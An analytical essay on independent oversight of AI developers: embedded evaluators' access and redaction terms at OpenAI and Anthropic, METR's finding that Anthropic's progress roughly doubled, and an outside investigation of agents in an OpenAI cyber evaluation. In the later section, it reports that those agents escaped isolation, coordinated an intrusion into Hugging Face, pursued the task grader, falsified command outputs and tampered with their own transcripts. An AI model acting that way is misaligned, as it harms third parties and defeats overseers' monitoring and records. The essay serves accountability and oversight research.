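Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

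The companies worried that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having a company employee observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. An observer might deter employees from speaking frankly, and limiting evaluators to one company at a time would make it harder for any one person to compare companies.

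Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to the work must submit their reports for Anthropic's approval until they know its models better. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve entire reports, that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

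These disputes would continue even if both sides acted in good faith. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. How much computing power a company uses and how much it gains from each improvement in training are trade secrets, but they are also some of the best evidence of how fast its models are advancing. When METR assessed that question at Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

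An evaluator's right to disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions is therefore valuable. An overseer would learn from the disclosure that evidence is missing, though not what it was, and a regulator with legal powers could then demand it.

### OpenAI's first pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The subjects of the assessments are well chosen, since someone testing a released product could see hardly any of this.

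Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. The table compares the terms of both pilots with the Forum's conditions. The terms listed for Apollo come partly from the company's posts, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

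| Term | The Forum's condition | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as highly privileged staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant training data; test results; monitoring records |
| Redaction | Time-limited, for critical interests only | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
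| Other limits on publication | None | No results about internal-only models | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Openness about limits | Full terms of the evaluation | What Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions | Effect of redactions and refused confirmations on its conclusions |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but its pilot has some strong terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can appeal to company executives and then to the committee.

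The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem for outside overseers. These models matter most for a decision to limit internal deployment, and no one outside OpenAI can test them independently. The board committee will learn what Transluce found about them and can presumably press the company to act, but a regulator who reads only the public report won't learn of those findings.

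Apollo's rule about conversations has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misremember something or misunderstand another team's work. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits what Apollo can conclude. An occasional refusal would be a useful warning, but if OpenAI refused routinely, readers would learn very little from any one refusal.

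The rules also restrict conversations with staff. NPR reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". But a list of approved contacts may leave out the person who knows about an unexpected problem.

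OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. By early December, the limits had already drawn public complaint. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

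Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI agreed to voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right, though the pilots still provide more information than a system card could. Outsiders know roughly how much more because the evaluators have published their terms.

### Who the evaluators are

The usual worry about embedded evaluators is that they will grow too fond of the staff they work alongside. Chiodo imagines auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

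Short stays would reduce the risk of capture, but six weeks is little time to understand a large company. Embedding several organisations, as the Forum proposes, is probably a better safeguard. They are unlikely to all become equally friendly with the staff, and a disagreement between them would alert readers to a problem.

Shared backgrounds could weaken that safeguard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry and to one another. Many grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, and people move between these organisations and the developers. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

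Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, whose model the proposal appears to borrow. Resident inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down, whereas an embedded evaluator works for a private organisation that the developer has invited in and has no power to order anything.

Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds several gaps in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not jobs they have recently left or are discussing. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR researcher who contributed to the Frontier Risk Report after leaving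 OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. This might matter for Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing models at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also uncertain. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

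Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could add questions about the past four years of employment and about job offers. It could also copy a rule that Bak-Coleman finds in American heart-disease guidelines, which lets experts with ties to a competing company discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots already have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

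An evaluator's hope of being invited back is much harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman lists it among the things AEF-1 cannot address. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests that the problem is real. METR needed the companies' cooperation and made some of its decisions accordingly, although no company paid it to leave anything out. Unlike a rule about shareholdings, a legal right to enter would have removed this dependence, because the evaluator could return whether or not the company liked its last report.

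Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave overseers without enough expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for each role in the development team, since any role without a counterpart "can't be audited". Most people who know how to train a leading model learned it at one of a few companies. An overseer therefore has to accept some conflicts of interest, and should at least insist on knowing what they are.

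More money could increase the supply of experts. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, but Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so an overseer should ask how much of that work involves Claude before relying on Accenture's findings.

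Developers still choose their evaluators. Each member of Transluce's team needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, since these people will see valuable secrets. Anthropic has published criteria for its own choices, including that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company. But a developer could meet every published criterion and still pick the least demanding candidate. A regulator could remedy this by approving a list of qualified organisations and assigning one to each developer. The developer could object on security grounds but not choose the replacement.

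### Employees as a source

Employees often know about a problem before anyone documents it, and an evaluator can learn of it only if those employees feel free to talk. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation against employees who speak up, and in April 2024 the company introduced a hotline that employees can use anonymously at any hour. The policy also confirms their right to report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. That right does not cover conversations with METR's staff, because METR is a private non-profit.

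Clear written rules about what employees may discuss with evaluators would protect them as well as the company's secrets. The approved list in Apollo's pilot provides some of that clarity, because the employees on it know they may talk. Employees who are not on the list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. Someone who fears retaliation would have to use the company's own hotline or go to a government agency, where whistleblower law may offer some protection.

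## One assessment inside Anthropic: what was seen and what was published

Outsiders can rarely compare the evidence a developer holds with what it publishes. METR was able to do so at Anthropic in autumn 2026, when it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It saw a lot of internal data and read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of the speed-up and a separate review of the risk report.

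METR already had doubts about Anthropic's published evidence on this subject. In its February risk report, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had also relied substantially on unpublished material, and METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

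### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

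METR also received measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text) and from reinforcement learning, according to its own list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic even supplied forecasts of how a future model would perform.

Accounts differ on whether METR examined unreleased models directly. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to them, which could mean that it had some access. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try them. METR's list supports Brinsa's account, because it includes benchmark scores for internal models but not use of the models themselves.

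METR therefore had less access to the models than in its spring exercise with four companies, when it could test internal models itself. If Anthropic had set up a benchmark incorrectly, as OpenAI did with one of Astra's health tests, METR might have noticed an odd score but could not have repeated the test.

The records did include the date each model became available to most employees, which system cards often leave out. These dates allowed METR to place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

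### The terms

METR had set out its terms for such work in October 2026. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from either document, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, but METR still got more than it had expected.

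These terms were better than the ones METR had worked under shortly before. On 20 October, METR published a review of another section of the August risk report, about models acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

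Anthropic redacted far more under the better terms, probably because METR now knew more. Jurkovic and colleagues had based their October review solely on the internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. An overseer who judged the two documents by their redactions would wrongly conclude that the October review was more informative.

Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the work midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it. An overseer who wants to know whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities would have found the answer very useful.

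METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. During this period of close contact with Anthropic, one member of METR's team discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bak-Coleman found that the AEF-1 checklist omits job talks, among other ties, so METR disclosed more here than the checklist required.

### About twice as fast

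Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that software can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For each result, the last column of the table shows how long one year of progress at the new rate would have taken at the earlier rate.

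| Analysis | New rate ÷ old rate | Earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include and how to build the scale. Any index depends on an assumption about how much harder some tasks are than others, and a different assumption can make the gains of recent models look larger or smaller. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

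METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, so they no longer distinguish well between the best models.

Mowshowitz points out that with the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9, and made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump.

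The interviews were mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for a training run to finish.

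METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts that share below 50%. The argument uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress depends on research labour *L*, whether human or AI, and on the computing power *C* available for experiments:

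progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. If it also expands its computing power for experiments at the same rate, it only needs to double both. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand that computing power, and that some of the speed-up METR attributes to AI therefore comes from the extra experiments. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle the question, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster. Anthropic's records of spending on experiments would help a great deal in answering it, but outsiders can only guess at what they show.

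### What the redactions removed

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main evidence it could not discuss as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more capability out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below compares these omissions with what METR published.

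| Subject | What METR saw | What readers got |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores for released and unreleased models | The trend, with several alternative analyses |
| Stages of training | Measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning | No speed-up figures for individual stages |
| Algorithmic progress | Estimates | No estimates |
| Bottlenecks | Detailed evidence | The conclusion that METR found none |
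| Future models | Forecasts | No forecasts; researchers' view that more autonomous AI research could come soon |
| Staff opinion | About 15 interviews; surveys | Some remarks and poll results |

The missing evidence on bottlenecks is probably the biggest loss for an overseer. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or anything else that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers get only that conclusion, but someone deciding whether to restrict internal deployment now or wait for more evidence would also need to know how thoroughly METR had looked and how close any limit was.

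Mowshowitz infers that the benchmark analysis is only the part of the case METR was allowed to make publicly, and that the private case is stronger. He may be right, since METR based its conclusion on more than benchmarks. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. The hidden evidence therefore may not remove the doubts about the visible evidence.

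Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, who draws on an Associated Press report, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

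That is a sound reason for keeping training methods secret, and it fits Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. It is a weaker reason for withholding a bare ratio, because a competitor who learns that progress has doubled still has to work out how. However, figures for each stage of training might suggest where to look.

METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and noted that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Its complaint therefore probably deserves more weight than its tone suggests.

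### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covered the period up to 15 July and disclosed an internal model that the company did not plan to release. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this the same day, including Benzinga, whose *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

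METR also had the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to derive a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

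The public sentence was accurate as a statement of Anthropic's best estimate, but it would also have been accurate if that estimate had been much lower. Suppose the errors in such an estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 5% if the best estimate is 1.5, and about 46% if it is 1.97. An overseer might reasonably do nothing in the first case and start an inquiry in the second, yet Anthropic's public wording fits both. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, so it would have put the chance below 46%, but it clearly did not think the chance was negligible.

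*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's later system card for Opus 5.5 had a similar problem. Mowshowitz reports that it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, a range that also includes 1.97.

The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

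Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text. Cotra concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

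There are good reasons for caution. METR measured progress against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow one for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than the rate in that period, METR's 1.9 would become about 1.6. The policy also refers to overall progress, but METR's evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, the second condition is in doubt too.

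An overseer should have been asking these questions in August, but the public report gave little reason to ask them. METR's review appeared 12 weeks after the risk report and 16 weeks after the period it covered. Cotra reports that in the same week, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The delay may have done little harm in this case, because METR agreed that the risk in July was low. But an early warning is useful only if it leaves time to prepare, and a company whose models are improving twice as fast as before will make about as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

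### Which conclusions a reader can check

The comparison of the two risk reports is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the public version alongside the private passages that METR disclosed. Anthropic had the right to redact those passages but did not. This suggests that secrecy was not the reason for the vaguer public wording, unless the figures became less sensitive between August and November.

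Readers can question METR's assumptions and recalculate the trend from the published benchmark scores, but they can't retest the unreleased models, and neither could METR. The evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on tests that only Anthropic has run.

Readers have to trust METR on AI's share of the speed-up and the absence of bottlenecks. They have some reason to, since Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The team is therefore less likely to have found an acceleration because it was looking for one. But an overseer who trusts METR still cannot tell whether 80% is a better estimate than Tadepalli's figure of less than 50%, which matters if the choice is between restricting AI agents and restricting computing power.

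Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should read METR's full report. They could use METR's table to see which evidence to ask for first.

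## What investigators need after an incident

An investigator has to reconstruct an incident, find its cause, and judge whether the developer's remedy deals with that cause. Unlike an evaluator, who chooses the test conditions and can run the test again, an investigator studies an event that has already happened, often in conditions nobody planned. A developer can provide enough records to show what happened while withholding what an outsider would need to explain why.

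The same act by a model can have several explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about a new field it calls "model forensics", argues that a harmful act alone does not show that a model has harmful aims. Researchers who have looked further into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign reasons for it. The remedy depends on why the model acted as it did. Clearer instructions may help a model that misunderstood its task, but not one that understood the rules and broke them.

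### METR's framework

On 28 July 2026, METR, which had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* divides METR's questions into two groups. The first group covers the misbehaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers its causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address it.

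To answer all this, outsiders would need several kinds of access:

- **Running the models involved.** Investigators can recreate the situation and change one feature at a time, for instance by replacing an impossible task with a solvable one.
- **Complete transcripts.** These record what each agent wrote, did and received, so investigators can put events in order.
- **Staff interviews.** Employees can explain how the company made its records and what people noticed at the time.
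- **Searches of training data.** An AI classifier can go through the training records and count how often similar incidents occurred.
- **Ablation experiments.** Researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and compare its behaviour.

A search of training data can show that a behaviour became more common during training. An ablation can show which part of the training caused it, but this requires retraining the model, which is expensive for large models. METR suggests ablations only for the most thorough investigations. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

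### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber classifiers OpenAI had switched off for the tests.

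OpenAI's own technical report gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet; an internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI makes fixes and resumes its cyber evaluations |
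| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI therefore had a warning two weeks before the break-in. It made the connection partly by exchanging information with the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion.

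### The terms of the outside investigation

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the day after publishing its framework. Two METR employees did the work with one Redwood Research employee, who was under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
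| Questions | Seven; six resemble questions in METR's framework, and OpenAI asked for one about ExploitGym's role |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' full written reasoning |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth |
| Main model | No ability to query it |
| OpenAI's systems | No direct access, but the investigators could request data |
| Origins in training | Out of scope |
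| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |

Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, but the agreed period was longer. The difference was small in practice because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI told them that replacing the affected system on 6 July had erased the earlier messages from the board. OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old system's storage, so an investigator with a wider remit might have recovered those messages.

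OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the experiments most likely to reveal the cause. Encryption does not destroy a model, so OpenAI could still let investigators run it on isolated computers.

### Getting a complete record

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Its staff had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

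OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. If agents outside the collection wrote a share *p* of all messages, the chance of at most one untraceable message in 100 is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.047, so the missing agents probably wrote less than 5% of the messages. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches, and Wijk and colleagues estimated overall coverage at just over 90%.

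The check works because the messages and transcripts came from separate records. OpenAI supplied both, but a narrow selection of transcripts could not account for a full set of messages.

The fuller record also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully tampered with their own transcripts. If the work had ended after two days, as planned, the report would have omitted this.

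Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Logs from OpenAI's systems might have shown the cause, but the investigators could not search those systems themselves.

### What the investigators established

The agents were trying to pass their tasks, many of which were impossible. Within hours of setting up the main board, they worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

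Many of the agents were trying to find information about the grader at Hugging Face. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, this was the main aim of about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. But OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because protecting the solutions better would not have stopped agents from looking for information about the grader.

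The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

This makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, but some milder explanations remain possible. Agents on the board received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators could not pursue this because the origins of the behaviour were outside the scope of their investigation.

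At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified results of commands. The investigators found only small tests, but acknowledged that they might have missed subtler cases. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It may have meant different attempts or different logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so both accounts appeared on 26 August with the apparent conflict unresolved. An overseer would want it resolved, because OpenAI's plan to prevent similar incidents includes more monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions.

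### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the average were three million, one person working full-time would need almost 100 years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few outside groups could afford to repeat the work without a developer's help.

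The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to understand, and the investigators could check only part of them. One analyst omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified results.

The analysts also tended to take the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

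GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident they would have. They could have reduced the risk of missing a lie by having another developer's model read a random sample of the transcripts and comparing its findings with Sol's. If OpenAI was unwilling to send its records to a rival, it could have run a model with public weights on its own servers.

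Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and concludes that the idea "came up short". That is a fair judgement of the AI analysts' reliability, but it understates their usefulness. The investigators thought they could not possibly have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and a later AI search did find the falsified results.

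### How independent the investigation was

Some readers objected to calling the investigation independent. The investigators were there only because OpenAI had invited them. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and computing credits, and could remove non-public information. It also commented on successive drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

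The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They admit that this influenced their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The redactions probably did less damage than the limits on scope. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which is a more serious loss for anyone trying to find the cause.

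The public still learned far more than it would have from OpenAI alone. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short list. Four weeks later, OpenAI published 37 pages, informed partly by the outside investigation, and the investigators published 91. The investigators had also pressed OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts and could not have measured the tampering without it. A report from OpenAI alone might have left out the agents' interest in the grader, and readers would have had no other account to compare it with.

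### Causes and remedies

The terms left out several questions in METR's framework: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. They also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

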